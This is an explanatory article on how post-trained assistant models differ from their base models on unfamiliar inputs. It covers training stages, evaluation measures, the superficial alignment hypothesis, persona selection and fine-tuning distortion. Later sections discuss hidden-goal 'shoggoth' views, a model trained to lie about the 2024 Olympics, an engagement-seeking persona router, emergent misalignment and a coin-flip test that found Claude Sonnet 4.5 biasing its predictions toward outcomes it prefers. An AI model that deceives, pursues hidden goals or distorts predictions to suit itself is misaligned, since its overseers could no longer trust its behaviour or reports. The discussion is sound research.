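# How fine-tuned assistant models and their base models differ outside the training distribution

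## Base models, assistant models and what counts as out of distribution

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers turn such a network into a chat assistant in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text, most of it from the web, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example dialogues, judgements of its answers and tasks that a program can mark, until it behaves as an assistant. Users then give the assistant many inputs that post-training never covered. Researchers disagree about how post-training changes the base model's behaviour on such inputs.

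Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a base model and an assistant model with the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both complete it with George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, then continues with text rather like a scraped web page, including the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

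### The training stages

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining the developer adjusts the model's weights θ so that each actual next token becomes more probable, which means lowering the loss

−Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

over the tokens x_t of each document. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole sequence for a family of open models: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that accustom the model to long inputs. For the 32-billion-parameter model this took about 47 days, and post-training about nine.

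Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is the same as before, except that only the answer tokens count towards it, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples and Tülu 3 used about a million. In one of Lambert's training exercises, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred updates it gives short answers to the same prompts and ends them properly.

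Preference optimisation comes next. For each prompt x the developer has a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. One method trains a separate reward model r to score answers so that

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then trains the assistant to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and updates the assistant on the pairs themselves.

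In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, in maths and programming, from a program that checks the result. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model as it stood when the stage began, and D_KL measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref. A large β keeps the model near its starting point. The starting point also matters because the model learns only from answers it writes itself. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models an exact film quotation and rewarded only the complete string. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about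 3.5% of the time, learned it after a plateau of about 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Clay and colleagues found that RL could teach behaviour the base model almost never produced when near misses earned partial credit.

Post-training recipes vary in which stages they include and in what order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran RL before DPO, and a version of OLMo 3 7B trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. Some developers now train several specialised copies of a model and then train one final model to match them; Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages between them. Separating the effects of individual stages requires intermediate checkpoints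 (copies of the weights saved during training).

All of these stages present dialogue to the model through a chat template, a short piece of code that turns a conversation into one string of tokens. The template labels each message with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Special marker tokens open and close each message. In Lambert's example, the system message asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template wraps both messages in markers and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model, which is still predicting text, continues from there until it produces the closing marker.

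A base model can play the assistant to some extent without further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the base model continue the pattern.

### Unfamiliar to which training data?

An assistant model is trained first on pretraining text and then, in post-training, on a much smaller range of prompts and answers, called the tuning distribution. In comparisons of base and assistant models, "out of distribution" (OOD) normally means unlike the tuning distribution, so an OOD input can still be common in the pretraining text.

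Take the second half of a forum thread, with usernames and timestamps, no question and no chat template. Pretraining data are full of such pages and tuning data contain hardly any, so the thread is new only to post-training. A puzzle in a notation that somebody invents after both datasets closed is new to both. "What is the capital of France?" is familiar to both, since quiz pages and training dialogues alike are full of questions of that sort. (The reverse of the forum thread exists as well: the template's own marker tokens normally appear in the tuning data and nowhere else.)

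Even when an input is familiar to both models, they may be expected to answer it differently. Lambert notes that a base model may follow a question about France's capital with the same question about Germany and Italy, which is a sensible way to continue a quiz page. The assistant should write "Paris". Post-training involves both covariate shift and label shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language models on new data, defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to each the same, and label shift as a change in the right answers to the same inputs.

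The same survey classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. Most tested a model on data unlike its training or fine-tuning set, and far fewer looked at shifts between pretraining data and later data. Experiments that tested a pretrained model directly often just assumed that the test items were new to it. The survey predates ChatGPT, but the typical test input still seems to be one that is new to the tuning data, or is meant to be, and that nobody has shown to be new to the pretraining data. In most cases, only the developer could check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can therefore look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

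Researchers can tell whether a test item is new to a model if they control its training data or can search it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, and then introduces typing errors at a controlled rate. The errors are then new to the model, but it is only a toy model. Ettinger and colleagues publish the data for every stage of Olmo 3, so researchers can search it for any test item.

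### The difference between assistant and base

The quantity in dispute is a simple subtraction. Take a set of OOD inputs, score the assistant on them, score its own base model on the same inputs, and subtract:

Δ = assistant's score − base model's score.

If Δ is positive, post-training helped on those inputs. Many studies report something else, namely how far a model falls between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the two are easy to confuse. Here are four invented scores, in per cent correct:

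| | Familiar inputs | OOD inputs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Assistant model | 90 | 70 | 20 |

The assistant leads the base model by 20 points on the OOD inputs (Δ = +20), down from 30 points on familiar inputs. Its score drops by 20 points between the two, while the base model's drops by 10, so a comparison of drops gives 10 − 20 = −10 and favours the base model. This −10 is exactly the change in the assistant's lead. Δ is the relevant measure for choosing between the two models for an unfamiliar task, while the drop is more useful for judging how well the gains from training carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

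*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure. The assistant version of Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on a set of standard maths problems and 76.3% on a harder, altered set. This drop alone is not evidence that the base model would have done better on the altered problems.

Subtraction also requires the right pair of models and the same test conditions. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares InternLM2 models, has to use "internlm2-base-7b" because "internlm2-7b" went through extra pretraining that the assistant's real parent did not have. An assistant normally receives its input in the chat template and a base model receives plain text, so "the same inputs" means the same problems but seldom the same tokens. The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of models or the prompt format. On the standard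 maths set, Munjal and colleagues found the base version of Qwen3-14B 10.8 points ahead of the assistant under one automatic grader and 0.8 points ahead under another. For similar reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scoring rule as part of the test distribution.

### Capability and disposition

A model's score can change because its capability changed or because its disposition did. Capability is what a model can do under some prompt or sampling method, while disposition is what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, an assistant that refuses a harmless question may still be able to answer it. Capability is therefore hard to measure, because although a success proves that the ability is there, a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

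Post-training is beneficial for capability if the assistant can solve more of the OOD problems than its base model, harmful if it can solve fewer, and neutral if the difference (Δ) is within the noise. This comparison assumes that each model gets the prompting and sampling that suit it.

Judging a change in disposition requires an outside standard, usually what the developer and the users want. Lambert contrasts two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation, one brisk and one sympathetic, and there is no answer key to show which is better. A change is beneficial if it brings behaviour on unfamiliar inputs closer to the standard, harmful if it takes behaviour further away, and neutral if it makes no difference that anyone has reason to care about. People can reasonably classify the same habit differently. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar,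 the answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Most readers would pass over that wording, but a developer who wants the model to describe itself accurately would consider it a fault.

One common tool for getting at capability is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

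In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

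The choice of k in pass@k can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has two problems. The assistant always solves one and never the other, while the base model solves each in 10% of attempts. The assistant scores 50% at both k = 1 and k = 20, and the base model's score rises from 10% to 88%. A user who reads only one answer is better off with the assistant, even though the base model can reach both solutions. A large k also inflates scores from guessing. Random guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@20 of 99.7%, so a high score is weak evidence of ability when there are few possible answers.

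### Three views, and the models that can test them

The selection view is that post-training mostly selects abilities the base model already has and makes them reliable, so on unfamiliar inputs the assistant has roughly its base model's abilities but a different manner. The damage view is that training on a narrow range of dialogues and tasks overwrites or distorts more general mechanisms, which makes the assistant worse than its base model on inputs outside that range. The improvement view is that post-training teaches things that generalize well beyond its examples, so the assistant should do better than its base model. All three could be true of one model, on different tasks or after different stages of training.

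Testing any of them requires both models in a pair, and developers rarely release the base versions of their most capable models. Munjal and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights so that they would have the base checkpoints. Even open releases can lack a public base version, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B, one of the models they compare theirs with. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that clean pairs are harder to find at 70 billion parameters than at smaller sizes.

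This still appears to be the position in late 2026, judging by the models researchers use. *Coopshift* uses 21 released checkpoints from seven model lines, including SmolLM2 at 1.7 billion parameters and Tülu 3 at 8 billion. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses models downloaded in late September and early October, and lists chains of checkpoints from base model to finished assistant, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. These choices are indirect evidence, because small models are also cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* also supports this view, since its shutdowns for October 2026 include fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002, two of the company's old base models.

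The companies have the base versions of their own assistants. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, include a short story continuation by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than outsiders usually see. Of the pairs of base and assistant models that outsiders can test, the largest in Munjal and colleagues' comparison is Kimi-K2, with about a trillion parameters.

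## The view that fine-tuning selects abilities the base model already has

The best-known form of the selection view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already write like a patient expert, a bored forum regular or a spam page, and post-training determines which one the user gets. If that is right, a small tuning set should be enough, and the assistant should also handle requests unlike anything in that set, because its ability to answer them came from pretraining.

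### Small tuning sets, and none at all

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers (about 750,000 tokens), without preference training or RL. They took most of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote 200 of the answers themselves, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform. Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

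The researchers also ran a small OOD check. Of 50 test prompts that they examined closely, seven had no training example with even a similar format, and they added 13 more of that kind. LIMA failed on four of these 20 prompts, gave an acceptable answer to seven and an excellent answer to nine. It had failed on six of the original 50. This is encouraging for the selection view, but 20 prompts are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 12%, and Δ can't be calculated without the base model's scores on the same prompts. LIMA's ability to hold a conversation seems more telling. Its 1,000 training examples included no conversations of more than one exchange, yet it could hold one, and adding just 30 dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach conversation from nothing.

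Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and assistant models token by token. They had an assistant answer 1,000 prompts, always writing its most probable next token. At each position they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and looked up where it ranked the token the assistant had chosen. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the base model would also have picked most of the words giving the breed's name, weight and length. The two models' choices differed mainly on words like "However", "Here" and "cannot", and mainly near the start of an answer.

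These percentages overstate how alike the two models are, because the base model always predicts the next word after reading the assistant's own text up to that point. An opening "sorry" can determine the whole answer, and a base model that has just read an apology will choose most of the same words that follow, even though it might never have apologised on its own. Still, if the base model can continue so well after a few words in the right style, it presumably already had the content.

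Lin and colleagues then tested how well base models could do without tuning. They wrote a fixed prompt, URIAL, with general instructions and three examples of questions answered in the manner of a good assistant. On 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat assistants such as Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on qualities like helpfulness and factuality. Llama-2-70b-chat had been trained with both SFT and human preferences. Three examples can show a model what manner to adopt, but they contain almost no knowledge about the 1,000 instructions.

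### Where the hypothesis runs into trouble

The hypothesis fits style better than it fits maths and reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples taught a model the right style, but its maths and multi-step question answering remained well below what further tuning could achieve. Scores kept rising with more examples, roughly along a power law, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result. A base model given only the shallow part of an assistant's training was about as safe and polite as the assistant, but did worse on school maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

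Some of this dispute comes from the vagueness of the original claim, since "knowledge" and "capabilities" can mean almost anything. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ },

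which is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it may use the model. The program can contain a compressed prompt, a set of training examples with the code to train on them, or a small set of extra weights. LIMA's 1,000 examples and URIAL's three therefore go on the same scale. The hypothesis becomes the claim that many tasks which would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

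Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and treated their lengths as upper bounds on its length. They tested maths problems, translation and instruction following on SmolLM3 3B and on Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Getting the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter was enough for the same performance.

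A small program supports the selection view better than a large one does. A few kilobytes can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so a model that does well with so little help must have had most of the ability beforehand. But the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so an adaptation gigabytes in size is a sizeable fraction of a new model, and "selection" seems a poor word for it. A much shorter program might exist that nobody has found. At least on these three tasks, all of which are ordinary for an assistant, the hypothesis holds up well for decent performance and rather badly for the best performance.

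### Tuning compared with examples in the prompt

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) uses unfamiliar tasks to test whether instruction tuning, which is SFT on tasks phrased as instructions, lets a model solve tasks that its base model could not solve through in-context learning. With in-context learning, a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt can often continue the pattern and solve a new case.

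The researchers tuned 90 models themselves from the base versions of LLaMA-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, so they knew exactly which tasks the tuning covered. The tuning data came from 37 datasets in families such as summarisation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test task, they scored the tuned model without examples and the base model with examples from the task's own training set. As a control, they also scored the base model without examples, since it tends to do little better than chance in that condition.

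One variant separated understanding an instruction from solving the task. The researchers trained a model to write worked examples of each task it was given before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model could also use the examples on tasks outside the tuning data, which the researchers took as a sign that the tuned model had understood instructions for tasks it had not been trained on.

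Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the tasks from best to worst under two set-ups. They found a statistically significant correlation between the tuned models and their base models given examples, and it held across model sizes and families. The scores were closest on six tasks from BigBench, a large collection of unusual test problems, that belonged to none of the task families in the tuning data. On those six, no tuned model solved a task that the base model could not solve with examples. When the researchers translated prompts into Scottish Gaelic, or replaced labels like "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2", both kinds of model did worse. They concluded that pretraining data limit tuned models much as they limit base models, though the tuning tasks also have some influence.

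The selection view predicts this pattern for OOD tasks, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so an assistant that beat its base model by 20 points on every task would show a perfect correlation and a Δ of +20. The scores on the BigBench tasks also seem to have been close to those of the base model without examples, and two models that both fail a task will look alike whatever the tuning did. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the test tasks in pretraining. All the tuning was SFT on base models from 2023, so the results don't show what large-scale RL does.

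### The Assistant as a selected character

The studies so far mostly concern capability, but the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, applies the idea of selection to disposition. To predict a speech or a forum argument well, a network has to model the person behind it, including that person's aims and way of talking. A base model therefore learns to simulate many personas. The Assistant is another such persona, and post-training refines the network's representation of it. On this view, the way to predict what an AI assistant will do in a new situation is to ask what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

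Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect fine-tuning to draw on what the base model already has. Simulated personas are flexible because they already have to pursue many aims in many settings. Nearly all post-training consists of dialogue in which a knowledgeable and decent person could plausibly say the Assistant's lines, so adapting an existing character fits the data well. Gradient descent probably also tends to reuse existing structures, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. Post-training can still teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training, which on this account means learning that the Assistant knows the syntax.

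There is a stricter form, fine-tuning as conditioning, in which training does nothing except shift belief among hypotheses that the base model already holds. If h is a hypothesis about who is speaking, and the prompt x alone does not favour any hypothesis, then a training example with answer y changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) = P(y | x, h) · P(h) / Σ_h′ P(y | x, h′) · P(h′).

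Suppose a base model assigns probability to only three personas for the Assistant (the numbers here are invented). A user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the training answer points out that the plan leaves out the rent.

| Persona | Probability before | Chance of giving this answer | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid adviser | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Flatterer | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
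| Joker | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives the last column. A second similar example would bring the probability of the candid adviser to about 94%.

Suppose a user then shows the model a knitting pattern with a mistake in it, and nothing in the tuning data concerns knitting. The adviser would point out the mistake with probability 0.9, the flatterer with 0.2 and the joker with 0.3. The model's probability of pointing it out is the average of these, weighted by how likely each persona is. The single training example about rent raises that average from 43% to 71%. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model broadly harmful.

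The calculation also shows that the strict form of this view rules out new abilities. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so conditioning cannot take the model above the adviser's 90%. If none of the personas can read a knitting pattern, the trained model cannot read one either. Post-training changes only which inherited behaviour appears on an unfamiliar input, and how reliably. Marks and colleagues make a weaker claim. They describe the evidence on new abilities as mixed, because models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, while small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appear to learn to solve them from scratch.

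### Three predictions for unfamiliar inputs

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network may also contain something that is not part of any character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of opinions about this, which differ most in what they imply about the model's behavior far from the tuning data.

The operating-system view, at one end of the range, holds that the network is a neutral simulator and that any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates. On this view, the network should answer an unfamiliar question in a dialogue in keeping with the Assistant's character, and it should continue a text that contains no dialogue as the base model would. A looser version allows for simple additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whoever is speaking.

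The router view adds a mechanism, learned in post-training, that chooses among personas. In an example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to maintain several personas, estimate how bored the user is, and switch persona when boredom seems likely. The system then pursues engagement even if none of the personas has that goal. Such a router would be crude and fitted to the situations in training, so on strange inputs it might well pick the wrong persona, though the output would still look like some persona's behaviour.

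Deception is one case where it can be hard to tell a router from a single persona. Suppose post-training teaches a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them, or it could switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know them because his knowledge stops in 2020. Both give the trained answer, but they should differ on a question the training never covered. For example, if the model were asked about a 2022 election right after the Olympics question, Alice would know who won but Bob would not, assuming the model was still playing him.

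The shoggoth view, at the other end, is that the network has goals of its own, perhaps quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. The name comes from a fictional monster that internet cartoons show wearing a friendly mask. If this view is right, good behaviour in familiar situations is poor evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar ones, because in an extreme case the network could stop playing the Assistant altogether.

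### Tests outside dialogue

One way to look for such leftovers is to remove the dialogue format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, without the chat template. The model closed the quotation marks and some brackets, then continued with the settings of a Jupyter notebook (a file format for mixing code and notes), including the Python version number, rather than writing a poem. It apparently treated the request as a line of text stored in such a file, which is a reasonable guess for a text predictor.

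The reversion can also happen inside the template. When the user's whole message was "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a long stretch of Python. Programmers use "{prompt}" as a placeholder for a user's message, and the model seems to have continued the program around it.

Marks and colleagues treat the cat poem as evidence against strong shoggoth views, since in their experience assistants outside dialogue typically show no more sign of goals than base models do. The result fits the operating-system view, but they report it as an example of a general impression, without a count over many prompts. A network good at hiding its aims could also produce a notebook file. The result does support the view that the assistant inherits the base model's disposition on this kind of input, where months of training to be helpful left no visible trace.

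Their second test gave a different result. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide the model's task. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off at "it came up", and the model has to supply the next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Here it was writing the user's words, which it is rarely trained to do in post-training.

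To check that this wasn't just a bias toward the word "heads", Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 prefers with each of five that it disprefers. They used each pair twice, swapping which task was assigned to heads and which to tails, for a total of 50 inputs. After rescaling the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to one, they found that Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially more than 50% to the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

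This is hard to reconcile with the view of fine-tuning as conditioning. On that view, training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, which has no bearing on how a user's coin lands. A pure predictor should still put heads at about 50%, as the base model does, however strong its evidence that the Assistant hates poisoning people. Post-training has therefore changed something besides the model's beliefs about the Assistant, and if the coin is fair, it has made the prediction worse. Sonnet 4.5 likewise refused to continue a plain document that began as instructions for making anthrax, and always changed the subject, although the Assistant had no part in the document.

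Marks and colleagues suggest that "persona leakage" can reconcile this with the operating-system view. Post-training may make the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes, or in every character it plays, so the user in the story ends up with the Assistant's wishes. All the goals would still come from the Assistant, even where the Assistant is not speaking. A supporter of the shoggoth view would instead infer that the network itself has taken on the preferences. Alternatively, the network may have learned to expect stories in which events go the Assistant's way. This last explanation would be compatible with a broad form of conditioning, in which the hypotheses are about whole documents rather than one character.

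The coin test cannot separate these explanations. The dispreferred task in the published example is also dangerous, so a general reluctance to lead up to harmful text would have the same effect as a preference between tasks. Pairs of harmless tasks, one dull and one interesting, would be more informative. Leakage also makes OOD behaviour harder to predict, because the operating-system view fits a notebook file and a loaded coin equally well unless researchers can say in advance where the Assistant's traits will leak and how strongly.

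### Doubts about completeness and scale

In its short summary of the work, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. Marks and colleagues are much less sure that it is the whole explanation. They do not think their tests settle which of the views is right, and they accept that assistants can fall out of character. *The Assistant Axis*, a study of how models represent personas, likewise concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the region of the Assistant.

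The account is also rather easy to defend after the fact. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, then answered "No", and then corrected itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was simulating a character with contradictory traits, and doing so poorly. They may be right, but if any odd behaviour can be explained as poor simulation, very little could count against the theory. Predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence.

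Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the persona account will hold as post-training scales up. Developers increased post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had no impression that the account had become a worse guide, though this is an intuition and not a measurement. They expect further scaling to weaken their argument that post-training teaches little that is new, because far more RL gives a network far more opportunity to learn things that no persona contained. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL alone, so skilled pursuit of a goal does not require personas.

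The argument from reuse could hold for longer. It would fail if developers began training models on work that no human-like character does, such as reading raw data from industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Meanwhile, text about earlier chatbots keeps entering the pretraining data, so newer base models may start with a more detailed representation of an AI assistant for post-training to select.

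## The view that fine-tuning makes models generalise worse

People who think fine-tuning makes models generalise worse can agree that an assistant gets most of its abilities from pretraining. They worry that tuning changes weights the model also uses for everything else, and that nothing in the tuning process would reveal the harm. The theoretical basis for this argument is a result about image classifiers that Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

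### How tuning distorts features

A pretrained image network turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. To build a classifier, researchers add a final layer, the head, which combines the features into an answer. They can train only the head and leave the features alone, which is called linear probing, or they can train all the weights together, which is full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which both parts are linear:

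f(x) = v · Bx.

Here B computes the features of an input x, and v is the head.

The problem appears even with two input numbers and one feature, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose pretraining produced B = (0.9, 0.5), and the right answer is always twice the feature. Every tuning example is x = (1, 0) with the answer 1.8. The OOD test is x = (0, 1), where the right answer is 1.0.

Linear probing requires 0.9v = 1.8, so v = 2. On the test input it predicts 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, which is correct.

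Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and reduces the loss L = (v·b₁ − 1.8)², where b₁ and b₂ are the two entries of B. The gradients are

∂L/∂v = 2(v·b₁ − 1.8)·b₁
∂L/∂b₁ = 2(v·b₁ − 1.8)·v
∂L/∂b₂ = 0.

The last gradient is zero because the second input number is 0 in every tuning example, so b₂ stays at 0.5. With very small steps, the other two gradients keep b₁² − v² at its starting value of 0.81. Training ends when v·b₁ = 1.8, at v = 1.2 and b₁ = 1.5. The model then fits the tuning examples perfectly but answers 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 on the test input. Because b₁ grew, the head could fit the tuning data with a smaller v, which is too small for b₂, which did not change. Stopping early would not help, because v only rises from 0 to 1.2 during training, so the test answer never exceeds 0.6.

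The theorem extends this to many dimensions. It assumes that the pretrained features are good, that the head starts out wrong, and that the test data include directions missing from the tuning data. Under mild further conditions, the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training, however small the steps. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning.

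The proof also suggests training the head first and then all the weights as a remedy. In the example, probing gives v = 2, which already fits the tuning data, so every gradient is zero and the second stage changes nothing. The second stage would still change imperfect features, but probably much less than tuning all the weights from the start would.

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on real image networks with ten OOD test sets. In one case they tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

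| Method | Familiar images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning beat probing on only two of the ten OOD sets, both of which closely resemble the tuning data. It also did better when the researchers used a weaker pretrained network on an animal recognition task (71% against 66%). Both exceptions fit the theory, which expects probing to win only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy, which nobody could do in practice, raised full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing with settings chosen the same way.

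The direct measurement of distortion is weaker evidence. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167, whereas in the toy model the feature of the OOD input does not move at all. Real images of black bears and polar bears presumably share many directions, so the clean separation in the theorem is at best approximate.

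Another remedy is to average the weights of the base and tuned models, as Wortsman and colleagues do in a method called WiSE-FT:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_base + α·θ_tuned,

with α between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues cite it as concurrent work that eases the trade-off between familiar and OOD accuracy. The base model must already be able to do the task without a new head, as some image networks trained on captions can. A language model also meets this condition, and its assistant has weights of the same shape, so a developer can try the average without any more training.

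### From image classifiers to assistants

The theorem applies only partly to assistants. It depends on a head that starts out random or at zero, but a language model already has an output layer that turns features into token probabilities, and post-training normally continues from that layer. An assistant therefore starts out more like the classifier whose head the researchers trained first. That case involves little distortion, though the amount in an assistant depends on how well the old output layer suits the new answers.

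Another difference is that Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of tuning, so full fine-tuning's seven-point loss was relative to probing. Most of their pretrained networks could not classify anything before they had a head, so there was no base score from which to calculate Δ. Also, a painting of a bear should still be labelled "bear", whereas post-training is supposed to change how a model answers many familiar questions.

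The theorem shows that successful training can harm behaviour on inputs outside the training data, and that a low fine-tuning loss is no evidence against such harm. Experiments are needed to find out whether, and how much, this happens in language models.

### Tuning on a single task

The most obvious harm in language models comes from tuning on one task. A model tuned to label sentences may still produce labels when a user wants a paragraph. In 2022 Wang and colleagues called this format specialisation and proposed a remedy, ProMoT. It first trains a removable prompt, which absorbs much of the task's format, then trains the weights with the prompt attached.

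In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) looked for such effects over the course of pretraining. They tuned each of several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model, separately on several tasks with 6,000 examples per task, and tested the results with four worked examples in the prompt. Checkpoints tuned on classification, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same, scored on average 61.4% lower than the untuned checkpoints on generation tasks like summarising. Tuning on generation barely changed classification scores, but the untuned model was already near chance on those tasks, so its scores had little room to fall.

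It is unclear how much ability the models lost. The generation score measures the output's overlap with a reference text, so a model that replies with a one-word label scores close to zero even if it could still write a summary. Assistants are also tuned on far more than one task, so 61.4% is a poor estimate of how much a released assistant forgets.

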